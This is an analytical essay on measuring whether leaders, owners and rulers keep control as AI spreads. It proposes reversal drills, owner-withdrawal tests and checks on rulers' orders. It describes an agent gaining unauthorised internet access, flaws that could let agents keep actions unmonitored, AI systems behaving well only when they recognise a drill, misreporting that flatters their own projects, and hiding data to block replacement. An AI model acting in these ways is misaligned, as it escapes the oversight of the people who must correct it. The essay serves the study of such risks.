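According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the Hugging Face attack the company immediately halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, and allowed them to resume case by case. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September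 2026). Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI's new rules also moved the authority to stop a run. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity without having to find Altman first, which shortens the second and third steps. At the top of the company, OpenAI (2026) assigned its Safety and Security Committee to oversee its review of the attack. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it monitors, a rare public figure for the cost of being able to reverse an AI system's actions.

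On September 20, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, and OpenAI announced this on October 23. The company justified resuming by saying it had used teams of agents to attack its defenses, fixed the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

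Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the research organizations METR and Redwood Research said on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The 30-minute deadline would do little about such actions if they never set off an alert. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

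In late September, OpenAI also shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not stay reliably within what users had authorized. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's leaders made a lasting reversal if the new model passes the tests that its predecessor failed. If the company relaxed the tests instead, the reversal lasted less than two months.

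These events suggest that the heads of an AI company can still halt their own training within days and keep it halted for weeks. No public account describes agents or staff defeating an order to pause, but the companies wrote most of those accounts, and none gives the share of the affected work that stopped. The better evidence of relapse is that a model got online on September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced its stronger controls. Resuming training was planned, so it is not a relapse.

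### What one leader can stop, and what takes several

A chief executive who halts her own training run does not slow her rivals' runs, so whether AI development as a whole could slow down depends on several leaders. Anthropic's position on this changed in 2026. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it withdrew that pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators by itself and left the pace to be agreed with others.

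On one reading, competition already constrains these leaders. Amodei can stop Anthropic's training, but if he did so for a year, other companies would build the same systems and Anthropic would lose its customers and influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe this pressure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke in August of an urgent need to prepare for the same kind of development outside his company.

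On the other reading, the leaders could stop but don't want to accept the losses. Davidson argues that they are few enough to strike a deal, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that governments can regulate all the companies at once. A company about to sell shares to the public has a clear reason to describe its ambition as a necessity. Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

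The table shows why the companies would keep going on either reading, with invented scores for how much a chief executive likes each result.

| Result | If competition binds her | If she prefers to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies pause | 3 | 3 |
| Only her rival pauses | 4 | 6 |
| Only she pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Both companies continue | 1 | 4 |

In both columns, she does better by continuing, whatever her rival does. The columns differ only in whether she prefers a joint pause to a joint race. If competition is what keeps her from pausing, she would accept an enforceable agreement to pause, because a joint pause is worth 3 to her and a joint race is worth 1. She would refuse the agreement if she prefers to continue, since a joint race is then worth 4, more than the 3 she would get from a joint pause.

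An investigator can therefore learn more from how companies respond to a proposed pause than from their leaders' statements of regret. She could ask each company to sign a commitment to pause that takes effect only if every named rival signs too and inspectors can check compliance. A refusal would suggest that the company prefers to keep racing, unless it had a good reason to distrust the inspectors. A signature would be weaker evidence that it wants to pause, because a company that expects a rival to refuse can sign without expecting to have to pause. Funding verification, or lobbying for a law that would bind the company itself, would be stronger evidence.

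By this standard, Amodei's essay is some evidence for the first reading, since he publicly asked for coordination and accepted evaluators without waiting for anyone else. But it does not commit Anthropic to slow down even if the others agree. The short pauses count against the strongest version of the first reading. OpenAI stopped important training twice in about two months and was still releasing leading models in November, so not every delay makes a company fall behind. These pauses don't show whether a company could survive a year-long one, which none of them has tried.

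If a handful of executives and heads of government could slow AI development by agreeing to do so, but haven't because they like where it is going, that is elite capture or a step towards it. If they all seriously tried to slow it and failed, they would be in the same position as the president who could stop the digging but not the race.

### Reversal drills

Real incidents are rare, and it is hard to tell from them whether a leader who failed to reverse an AI system's actions was unwilling or unable. In a reversal drill, the leader agrees in advance to give the order, so unwillingness can't explain a failure. An investigator, perhaps an outside auditor, lists the operations that AI systems run for a government or company and picks some at random. The leader then orders each one stopped or changed, without warning the staff or the systems. The investigator records how long the change takes,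 how much of the order takes effect and what it costs. She also checks whether the same work has continued somewhere else, as the river diversion did under another budget line. Some weeks later, before the leader lifts the order, she returns to see whether the change has held.

A clean record proves less than it seems to. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of no failures in n independent drills is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this equal to 0.05:

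(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

Thirty drills without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 percent. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of drills gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 drills without a failure. One failure in 30 drills raises the upper limit to about 15 percent.

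The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent and similar to the cases that matter. If each ministry uses one system throughout, the results of drills within that ministry are likely to be correlated. With ten drills in each of three ministries and a correlation of 0.5 within each ministry, the thirty drills would provide only as much evidence as five or six independent ones, and a failure rate of about 40 percent would remain possible. The drills must also resemble the cases that matter, because thirty successful changes to the parking-permit system would not show that a president could halt the system that manages the power grid. The investigator should sample high-stakes operations separately and accept that these samples will be smaller.

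A misaligned system could also behave well whenever it recognizes a drill, so the orders should look exactly like real ones, arrive through the usual channels and sometimes be real. OpenAI's exercise before it resumed training instead tested whether agents could escape. To test its 30-minute rule, the company could plant realistic alerts at random times, including at night, and record how often the teams paused the run in time.

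Some drills, such as switching off the software that allocates ambulances, are too dangerous to run in full. Staff can instead run the manual alternative alongside the AI system for a day and compare the results. Several AI companies could also hold a joint drill, stopping comparable training runs for 48 hours while inspectors watch. This would test the inspections that a longer pause would need, though it would not prove that the companies could sustain a pause for a year. If a company declined to take part, the investigator would also have some evidence about its willingness to pause.

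### When there is nothing left to go back to

England's ministers could replace the algorithm's grades over a weekend because teachers had already estimated their students' grades. If Ofqual had stopped asking teachers for estimates years earlier, Williamson could have withdrawn the algorithm just as quickly, but he would have had no other grades to issue, and universities would have had to wait or guess.

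Dependence makes reversal harder gradually, and lost skills can make it harder suddenly. For example, a ministry might have 400 engineers who can plan water projects without AI, and need at least 200 of them to return to human planning. It hands the planning to an AI system and stops hiring, and each year 10 percent of the remaining engineers leave. After six years, 213 remain and the minister could still switch back within weeks. A year later only 191 remain, and she would first have to train people, which takes years. A drill in the sixth year would have gone well, but its result would soon have been out of date. An investigator should therefore repeat drills and track how many people can still do the work.

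If people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, as Kulveit and colleagues predict, the number of skilled workers will start to fall before AI is good enough to replace them. AI systems can be copied by adding computing power, but replacing an experienced engineer takes years of training. Kulveit and colleagues also expect dependence on AI in one area to make reversal harder in others. For example, a government that wanted to rebuild its human staff might depend for tax revenue on the companies selling it AI.

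Davidson is more hopeful because all this would happen slowly. A gradual loss of control gives people time to understand it and more reason to stop it as it gets worse, and they could use powerful AI to help. This is persuasive as long as somebody keeps measuring the loss of control and the AI systems that help are trustworthy. It is weaker where people would have to rely on the same systems they are trying to bring back under control. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That may well be the only way to keep up, but an executive who wanted to stop those models would then have to rely on some of them for information about what was happening.

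Leaders who are unwilling to reverse what AI systems have done can become unable to reverse it without anyone noticing. For example, a minister might choose each year for six years not to return to human planning, and that choice may serve her well. By the seventh year she can no longer return to it, even if she has noticed no change.

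## Testing whether wealth still gives control

Owners can keep all their shares while losing the ability to decide what their companies do, just as a minister can keep her office when she can no longer return to human planning. Suppose Eklund, a very rich founder in the country with the diverted river, changes her mind and wants the river back. Her wealth affects the digging only through several intermediate steps, any of which could fail.

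| Link | Test | Data available now |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | She sells part of her stake, or sues someone who has taken it. Does the transfer go through? | Good: share registers and court records |
| Income | She asks for a payout that nobody had planned. Does the cash arrive? | Partial: accounts show past payouts, not what owners could have had |
| Purchasing power | She buys something scarce that is of no use to AI systems. Does her income buy more of it than ten years ago? | Good: prices of land, electricity and labor |
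| Votes over management | She and other owners vote out the directors. Do the new directors' decisions take effect? | Good for listed companies, poor for private ones |
| Management's direction of AI systems | A chief executive with different aims takes over. Does the company's conduct change? | Partial: executives' careers are public, but few companies disclose what their AI systems decide |
| Influence on policy | Does the government adopt what owners favor more often than what they oppose? | Partial: polls cover the affluent but rarely the very rich |

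Owners can sometimes keep control after losing one way of turning wealth into control. An investor without votes, for example, may still get her way by threatening to move her money elsewhere, so losing the votes matters most if she can't make that threat.

### Who gets the income when wages disappear

Most people live on wages, so automating nearly all work could leave them with nothing. But Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that humans would still receive the income the economy produces. If nobody pays AI systems wages, all income comes from capital, and humans own the capital.

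Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why capital's share of national income would grow. In developed countries, that share has historically been between 20 and 40 percent. Extra machines lose value when there are too few workers to use them, while workers become more valuable and their wages rise. Once robots can do all the work, extra machines stay useful, and capital's share approaches 100 percent.

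Suppose Eklund owns 1 percent of her country's capital, and capital earns 40 percent of national income, so she gets 0.4 percent of the total. If capital's share rises to 100 percent and the economy grows tenfold, her income will be 25 times as high. Most people would do much worse. Trammell and Patel note that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no stocks in 2022. Small investors also miss many of the fastest-growing companies because they usually can't buy shares in private firms, which hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

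All this points to elite capture by owners, and it supports the *Gradual Disempowerment* commenter's expectation that shareholders would stay rich and spend as they like. But Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, that economic debates about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One assumption here is that an AI system is capital like a lathe, so its owner gets what it produces.

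### Can the owners get their money out?

Critics of Davidson's argument suggest several ways the income could fail to reach the owners. One is that the law might let AI systems own property and keep their earnings. Davidson expects competition among AI systems to push their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them, which would leave them little to save. Governments could also tax their earnings at more than 50 percent. One critic replied that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, yet some earn more than their costs, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages. An investigator could look for wealth held by AI systems by checking registers of companies' ultimate owners for assets that trace back to no person. Charitable foundations already have no owners, so she would also have to ask who directs each one.

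AI systems could use up owners' income without owning anything. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that AI systems could blur the line between consumption and investment. If a planning system builds a data center that serves only its own aims, the accounts will still record an investment. Davidson called this a distinctive and interesting way for the economy to tip towards what AI systems prefer. In his strongest case for joint disempowerment, people have to use systems that return a tiny bit of value and divert more than 99 percent. Eklund's statements would then show 25 times her original income, but she could use only a hundredth of it, which is a quarter of what she started with.

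Low payouts from companies may not show that their owners have lost control. Trammell and Patel expect the largest fortunes to go to people who save almost everything, so low payouts would be normal under elite capture too. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million a year and reinvest $99 million of it for twenty years. Their accounts could be identical even if one has a patient owner and the other has an AI system that would never pay out more.

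Asking for a withdrawal would tell the two companies apart. Each owner agrees in advance to demand $30 million on a date that an auditor picks at random. At the first company, the cash arrives within a week. At the second, the system reports that it has committed the money to long contracts and that canceling them would cost more than $30 million. A single refusal might have an ordinary explanation, such as a half-built factory. If owners kept getting refusals regardless of the state of the business, that would be evidence of joint disempowerment. The withdrawals would also test Davidson's claim that an owner can safely compete by letting AI systems make money without oversight, because she gains only if she can eventually get the money.

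Eklund must also be able to buy things with the cash. If her income rises 25-fold while the price of land, power and water rises 50-fold, she can afford half as much of them as before. Which prices rise could also help show whether people are still doing the buying. Trammell and Patel imagine the super-rich bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, which would be a sign that they are. If energy and desert land became expensive while beaches became cheap, the money would be going into production, though the owners might have chosen to spend it that way.

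Other critics worry that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live on capital depend on the state even more. Davidson replied that everything already depends on state enforcement. The response was that theft does limited harm to someone who can still earn a wage, but may leave a pensioner to starve. This gives small savers good reason to worry. For the very rich, it mainly means that rulers may gain power over owners, which would be elite capture by rulers.

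### Keeping up with AI competitors

Even if owners can withdraw their money, rivals might overtake them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason this need not happen in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI system could do to gain influence over the distant future, a similarly sized group of people could gain about as much by doing something analogous. Under this assumption, people who start with 99 percent of the world's resources and have AI systems that serve them should be able to keep most of their influence.

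Christiano allows for exceptions. If unaligned systems held 1 percent of resources and used all of it to gain future influence, while people used only a tenth of theirs because they also want to enjoy life, the systems would end up with about 9 percent of the influence. He treats this as a one-time loss, after which people could still keep up. In a reply to critics, he added that he was particularly worried about people handing their resources to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

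Wei Dai, one of those critics, objected that an AI system that goes along with its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands and pursues the user's goals, especially if unaligned systems can exploit the mistakes. Christiano answered that the user need not choose the strategy. Eklund should tell her system to make money and keep her in control of any company it starts and its profits, rather than tell it to start a car company because she has heard they are profitable. This is a good answer if she asks for both, but an owner who asks only for money may get a company that nobody can redirect.

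Another participant in the discussion of Davidson's notes thinks many owners would knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a century and then their AI systems take over. Each owner who accepted would pressure the others to do the same, because they too would need power now to have any later.

An investigator can test for this pressure by comparing companies whose owners keep a working veto and the right to withdraw cash with similar companies whose owners have given these up. If both groups grow at about the same rate, owners can stay in control without their companies falling behind. If the companies without an owner's veto grow by 12 percent a year and the others by 8, the faster group's share of the market will rise even if no owner changes her mind. If the two groups started at the same size, the faster one would be about twice as large after nineteen years.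 The comparison could mislead if the companies that give up the veto were already run more ambitiously, so she should also look at how a company's growth changes after its owner gives it up.

Living people can also lose control of wealth even if every AI system follows its instructions. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to rely more on trusts that give their heirs an income but no right to spend the capital quickly. AI could make such commitments much harder to break. Eklund's grandchildren might legally benefit from a vast fortune that an AI system manages exactly as she instructed before her death. No living owner would control that fortune, though a government that could change the law on trusts still would.

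### Owners lost control of companies long before AI

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that shareholders already have little idea what their companies do. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside banking. They classified 44 percent of the companies, with 58 percent of the group's combined wealth, as controlled by their managers. Shares in these companies were so widely spread that no owner or group of owners held enough to control them. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin later objected that Berle and Means had often presumed management control without firm evidence.

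The baseline for owners' control is therefore well below 1, and it differs between companies. Many people now hold shares through index funds, whose managers cast the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, has a majority of the votes at Meta although he owns a much smaller part of the company. An investigator in 2035 would learn very little from finding that small shareholders had no say over an AI-run company, but more from finding that a majority shareholder had none.

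Berle and Means's work also supports the commenter's view that shareholders would stay rich. Dispersed owners had little control over managers for most of a century and still received dividends. But managers had personal reasons to protect owners' interests, because they could lose their jobs, go to prison for fraud, or become rich if the share price rose. These incentives may not work on an AI system, so owners would depend on how its developers had trained it and on whether someone could replace it.

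### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board crisis shows that the right to choose a company's management can give little control over the company. In November 2023, a nonprofit board governed OpenAI. Investors could not vote on board members, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

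The board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, and a law firm hired by OpenAI later found that the directors had acted within their discretion. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis put at risk. Late on November 21, the company announced Altman would return. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

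The directors carried out their decision, but other people (an executive, an investor and the staff) got it reversed in less than a week. The directors' defeat was not a step towards joint disempowerment, because Altman and Microsoft got what they wanted.

The staff won because OpenAI needed them. If AI systems did most of the research, a board could ignore a threat to quit, and the outcome would depend on whose instructions the systems followed. The board might dismiss a chief executive quickly and permanently, or the systems might continue to obey him, as in the takeovers that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. If the systems obeyed neither, both would have lost control. A company could test this in advance by having the board suspend the chief executive's access for a day while auditors record whose orders the systems carry out.

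### What changes when the boss changes

Boardroom crises are rare, but companies often replace their chief executives. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar used executives' moves between companies to measure how much individual managers influence what companies do. They tracked about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two large US companies. If two companies both made more acquisitions while the same executive was there, the increase was probably due to her. Bertrand and Schoar found that individual managers affected many decisions, including acquisitions, dividends and cost-cutting.

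Their method could include AI systems as well:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + mⱼ + sₖ + eᵢₜ

Here y is something that company i does in year t, such as the share of its profit it spends on computing. The company's usual level of y is a, and b captures whatever affects all companies that year. The effect of executive j is m, the effect of AI system k is s, and e is whatever remains unexplained. Bertrand and Schoar's model did not include s. If the differences between executives' effects shrink over the years while the differences between AI systems' effects grow, companies' conduct is coming to depend more on which system they use and less on who is in charge.

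The baseline for this test is uncertain. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) examined companies whose chief executives left for reasons such as death, illness or ordinary retirement. Their policies changed no more than usual after these departures. Policies did change unusually strongly after other departures, which suggests that boards had wanted a new direction and hired someone to take it. This makes the effect of an individual executive harder to establish, but the finding is useful for testing owners' control because boards are supposed to act for the owners.

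An investigator should look for new owners who want something different from the previous owners and say so beforehand, such as a charity that inherits a mining company and promises to close its coal mines. If old and new owners all want the highest possible profit and a faithful AI system delivers it, nothing will change even though the new owners have full control, so the lack of change is not evidence that they lack it.

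Suppose a researcher finds 60 changes of ownership from before AI in which the buyer promised an unusual policy. Forty of these companies adopted the policy within two years, compared with 10 of 60 similar companies whose owners had opposed it. The owners' control over the policy was therefore 40/60 − 10/60, or 0.50. Among companies run by AI systems, the figures are 13 of 60 and 10 of 60, so control is 0.05. If the two sets of promises were equally hard to keep, the later owners have lost nearly all their control over such policies. She would still have to find out who has gained it. Researchers have applied the same idea to national leaders, whose deaths and replacements are easier to date.

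### An AI system on the board

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, seems to be a direct example of AI taking over from owners. In October 2025, the fund presented SKAI, an AI system, as an independent board member with voting rights, according to its *First in the Region* (2025). The board's decisions include the pricing of shares, large borrowings, and the purchase or sale of 10 percent or more of another company, according to Ospanov's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025).

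But SKAI's formal power is small. The government is the fund's only shareholder and chooses its board, which the prime minister chairs, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*. SKAI is one of eight members, so its vote could matter only if the other seven were almost evenly split. It took part in six of the board's 21 meetings in 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*. The report describes SKAI analyzing regulations and past board decisions but mentions no vote.

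According to the government's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported procurement figures at its first meeting showing that support for domestic producers had grown by 75 percent compared with the same nine months of the previous year. It also predicted that the fund would exceed its annual target. The meeting ended with instructions to the fund's managers, and the account attributes no decision to SKAI.

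SKAI's board seat may not be lawful. Ospanov, a lawyer, points out that Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors. He also notes that people have to upload SKAI's documents, set up its participation and sign its ballots when the board votes in writing. These people could influence SKAI's position, so an investigator should ask who they are and who instructs them.

On this evidence, SKAI does the work of an analyst, despite its title of director, and the government has lost no visible control over the fund. The fund's less publicized plan to extend its AI tools across its companies may matter more. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* sets a target of up to 70 percent of decisions taken with AI support within two years. "AI support" could mean a spelling check or a recommendation that nobody questions. To find out, an investigator would need SKAI's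 recommendations, the directors' positions before they saw them, and the final decisions.

### Do the rich still get the policies they want?

Eklund could also try to save the river through the government. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examines whose wishes affect US policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a proposed policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles, recorded where major interest groups stood, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

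In Gilens and Page's model of US policymaking, a change that one in five affluent Americans favored had about an 18 percent chance of adoption, and one that four in five favored had about a 45 percent chance. The difference of 27 percentage points is a rough measure of affluent Americans' control over policy. Once the model accounted for affluent people and interest groups, the preferences of average citizens made almost no difference.

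The finding drew much criticism. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the model explains little about which policies the government adopts and that its estimates are unreliable. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the middle class and the affluent agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. They disagreed on only 185, and the affluent got their way on 53 percent of those. Average citizens therefore often got what they wanted, perhaps because richer people wanted it too. The critics have shown that the gap in influence is much less certain than the original headline figures suggest, but not that average citizens have as much influence as the affluent.

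A weakness that matters more for telling elite capture from joint disempowerment is that people at the 90th percentile are mostly well-paid professionals and managers, not owners in the sense used here. If AI replaces lawyers and doctors, they may lose political influence along with everyone else while billionaires gain it. An investigator who reran the study unchanged could see the affluent losing influence and wrongly conclude that the elite was losing control.

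The investigator should therefore survey people who live mainly on capital separately. This is difficult, but Page, Bartels and Seawright (2013) managed to interview 83 wealthy people from the Chicago area about their policy preferences. The new study would need a larger panel, the same questions for all groups, and answers collected before any AI system gave advice on the issue. If capital owners' influence rises while that of citizens and professionals falls, elite capture is more likely. If all three groups lose influence, rulers may still have gained it, so she would have to measure rulers' influence separately.

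The test would take about eight years. Gilens and Page had about 80 questions for each year they covered, and at that rate the four years from 2027 to 2030 would provide about 320. The last ones would need another four years to show whether the government had acted, so the final results would come at the end of 2034. If owners favored half of the proposals and opposed the other half, the margin of error on their control would be about 0.10. The test could then detect a fall from 0.27 to nearly zero, but not one from 0.27 to 0.20. In practice the margin would be wider, because owners and citizens agree so often.

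### Who has the control that owners lost

Owners can fail every test in this section while other people remain in charge. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. He later gave up control of the company. An investigator who looked only at owners would see that Ma could no longer direct his own firm and miss that officials could. If an AI company's owners lost control this way, the result would be elite capture by rulers.

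AI may also make it easier for owners to escape state control. Trammell and Patel point out that robot factories would not need local workers, so investors could build them almost anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and moves all new investment out of one when it raises taxes. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the other country will have twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade. If capital earns 100 percent, this takes a year. Rulers could then lose tax revenue to owners without any AI system gaining control.

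To find out who has gained control, the investigator changes one thing at a time, or waits for someone else to change it, and checks whether the company's conduct changes in response.

| What changes | If officials have control | If competition does | If the AI system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's owner or chief executive | Little effect | Little lasting effect | Little effect |
| The orders that officials give the company | Conduct changes | Changes, but the company loses ground unless rivals face the same orders | Little effect |
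| The policy of all major rivals at once, by agreement | Little effect without official approval | Conduct changes | Little effect |
| The AI system, for one from another developer | Little effect | Little effect | Conduct changes, unless both systems have similar aims |

These predictions are simplified, and real companies will usually show a mixture. If a company were unable to replace its AI system, that would itself be evidence that its managers had lost control.

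If conduct does follow the AI system, the system's developer might be steering its customers' companies. That would be elite capture by a different owner, even though every customer had lost control. The investigator could check by watching what happens when the developer's leaders change. If its systems then begin to run customers' companies the way the new leaders want, the developer's leaders have the control that the customers lost.

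## Testing whether rulers still direct the state

Officials who want to regulate or seize an AI company need people or machines to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The officers refused, though a unit of obedient machines would probably have attacked. The coup collapsed the next day.

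AI could strengthen a ruler while citizens lose their leverage over the state. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* lists the checks on power that AI might undermine: laws and elections, the spread of money and military force among many people, and access to truthful information. A ruler who weakens one of these checks can more easily weaken the others.

But a ruler who replaces her officials also loses the people who used to inform on each other. Suppose President Fonseca has a finance minister and a general who dislike each other. If the general exaggerates a threat to get a bigger budget, the finance minister has a reason to expose him. Fonseca then replaces both men's staffs with one AI system, which reports the threats, drafts three responses and carries out the one she picks. If it leaves out a fourth response that she would have preferred, nobody will tell her.

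An investigator can test whether Fonseca still directs the state by checking whether it carries out orders that go against the system's advice, whether she has an independent source of information, whether she can replace the system or its supplier, and whether policy changes when somebody else takes her job.

### Orders that go against the advice

Presidents had trouble getting people to carry out their orders long before AI. In *Presidential Power* (1960), the political scientist Richard Neustadt examined three orders that took effect at once: Truman's dismissal of General MacArthur, Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and Eisenhower's decision to send troops to Little Rock. He found five things they had in common. The president had clearly given the order himself, its meaning was clear, and he had made it public. The people who received it had everything they needed to carry it out and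 did not doubt his right to give it.

The investigator should use orders that meet Neustadt's conditions, so that confusion or disputed authority cannot explain a failure. She then compares the completion rate of orders that follow the system's advice with that of orders that go against it. Suppose that within six months, Fonseca's government completes 45 of the 50 orders the system recommended but only 6 of the 20 it advised against. The rates are 90 and 30 percent, a gap of 60 percentage points.

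A faithful system could produce part of the gap, because it would advise against projects that are likely to fail. The investigator should ask outside experts to estimate beforehand how hard each order will be to carry out. She should also calculate the same gap for the years when human officials gave the advice. If it was 20 points then, the new system or the people around it may be defeating orders that Fonseca could once have enforced.

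A faithful system might object at length to Fonseca's plan and then carry it out perfectly, so objections alone are not a bad sign. She should worry more about a system that praises the plan and never finishes it. The test produces data only when she goes against the system's advice.

### An independent source of information

Fonseca is unlikely to reject bad advice unless she can tell that it is bad. To check what the system tells her, she could send inspectors to forty randomly chosen hospitals, barracks and waterworks and compare their findings with its reports. If the system misreports one site in ten, forty visits have about a 98 percent chance of turning up at least one false report. The inspectors would have to choose the sites, travel and write their findings without using the system, since it could otherwise prepare for them. A second AI system from the same developer would not be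 an independent source, because it might have the same faults.

Autocrats have long had trouble getting honest information. People who expect punishment for dissent hide their opinions, so the ruler may get no warning of a revolt. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), this is why authoritarian governments quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read.

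The political scientist Eddie Yang asked whether AI solves the problem. He describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which people under repression watch what they say, which leaves less useful information in AI's training data. The abstract of his paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Yang tested the idea with an AI experiment and a dataset on censorship in China, and found that AI censored less accurately where past censorship and repression had been greater.

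Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that AI could feed an autocrat's mistaken beliefs back to him in a form that seems to confirm them.

More recent work makes the same argument. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* calls it the "authoritarian data problem" and presents it as a fundamental limit on what AI can do for autocrats. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the Chinese platforms WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI to scan text, photos and videos in real time and suppress sensitive content. It argues that repression leaves such systems biased and less able to detect dissent. Autocrats may be able to partly overcome this limit by using data from democracies, which Yang and a co-author point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* provide valuable information for AI that governments use for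 repression.

A commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* is more optimistic about what rulers will know. The commenter argues that power distorts a ruler's picture of the world because underlings have a strong incentive to report whatever flatters him, and that aligned AI would remove this problem. That seems right about officials, since a truthful system could bypass them and read the original records. But even a perfectly honest system cannot report opinions that citizens have never said or written down, so a ruler might know exactly how much grain is in every warehouse and still have little idea how many people want him gone. Yang's experiment doesn't show how large this gap would be, because it measured how well AI censors, which is a narrower job than advising a ruler.

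A badly informed ruler has not necessarily lost control to AI. If his system misjudges the public and he falls to a revolt, other people take over. The direction of the system's errors is better evidence. Suppose Fonseca's inspectors find 20 false reports, and 18 of them make the system's own projects look better than they are. If errors were equally likely in both directions, 18 or more would favour the system only about once in 5,000 times. Local officials might still be giving the system flattering figures, so the inspectors would have to trace each error to its source. If the false figures first appeared in the system's own work and repeatedly led Fonseca to approve things she would otherwise have refused, that would suggest joint disempowerment.

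### Replacing the system or its supplier

In 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet there. Musk refused, and Ukraine had no comparable service. The supplier of a government's AI system might be able to refuse in the same way, and a refusal could affect tax collection, hospitals and the army at the same time.

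A government can test its dependence on an AI supplier by moving one ministry to another supplier's system for a month. The investigator records how long the change takes, which services stop, and who has to agree to it. The government may own its data but have no right to the model, or own both but rent the computers they run on. Having three suppliers gives it less protection if all three built their products on the same model.

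If the move fails, the reason matters as much as the failure.

| What blocks the move | Who seems to have control |
|---|---|
| The supplier withholds data or threatens to cut off service | The supplier's owners |
| A foreign government forbids the new supplier to sell | Foreign rulers |
| Officials delay because they prefer the old system | The officials |
| Everybody cooperates, but the ministry cannot work without the old system | Perhaps nobody yet, but the ruler has lost a way of correcting the system |
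| The old system hides data or disrupts the move against its supplier's orders | The AI system |

The first two results would be elite capture, although the elite might live in another country. Only the last would be direct evidence of misalignment. A ruler who wants to stay in charge has a reason to keep a second supplier doing a small share of the work, even if this costs more. If she has no second supplier, the investigator should find out whether she was careless or the system had advised her that she didn't need one.

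### What changes when a ruler dies

If Fonseca directs the state, policy should change when someone with different aims replaces her. Comparing countries before and after a change of leader can mislead, though, because conditions in the country often cause the leader to change. For example, US voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom, and strong growth makes coups less likely.

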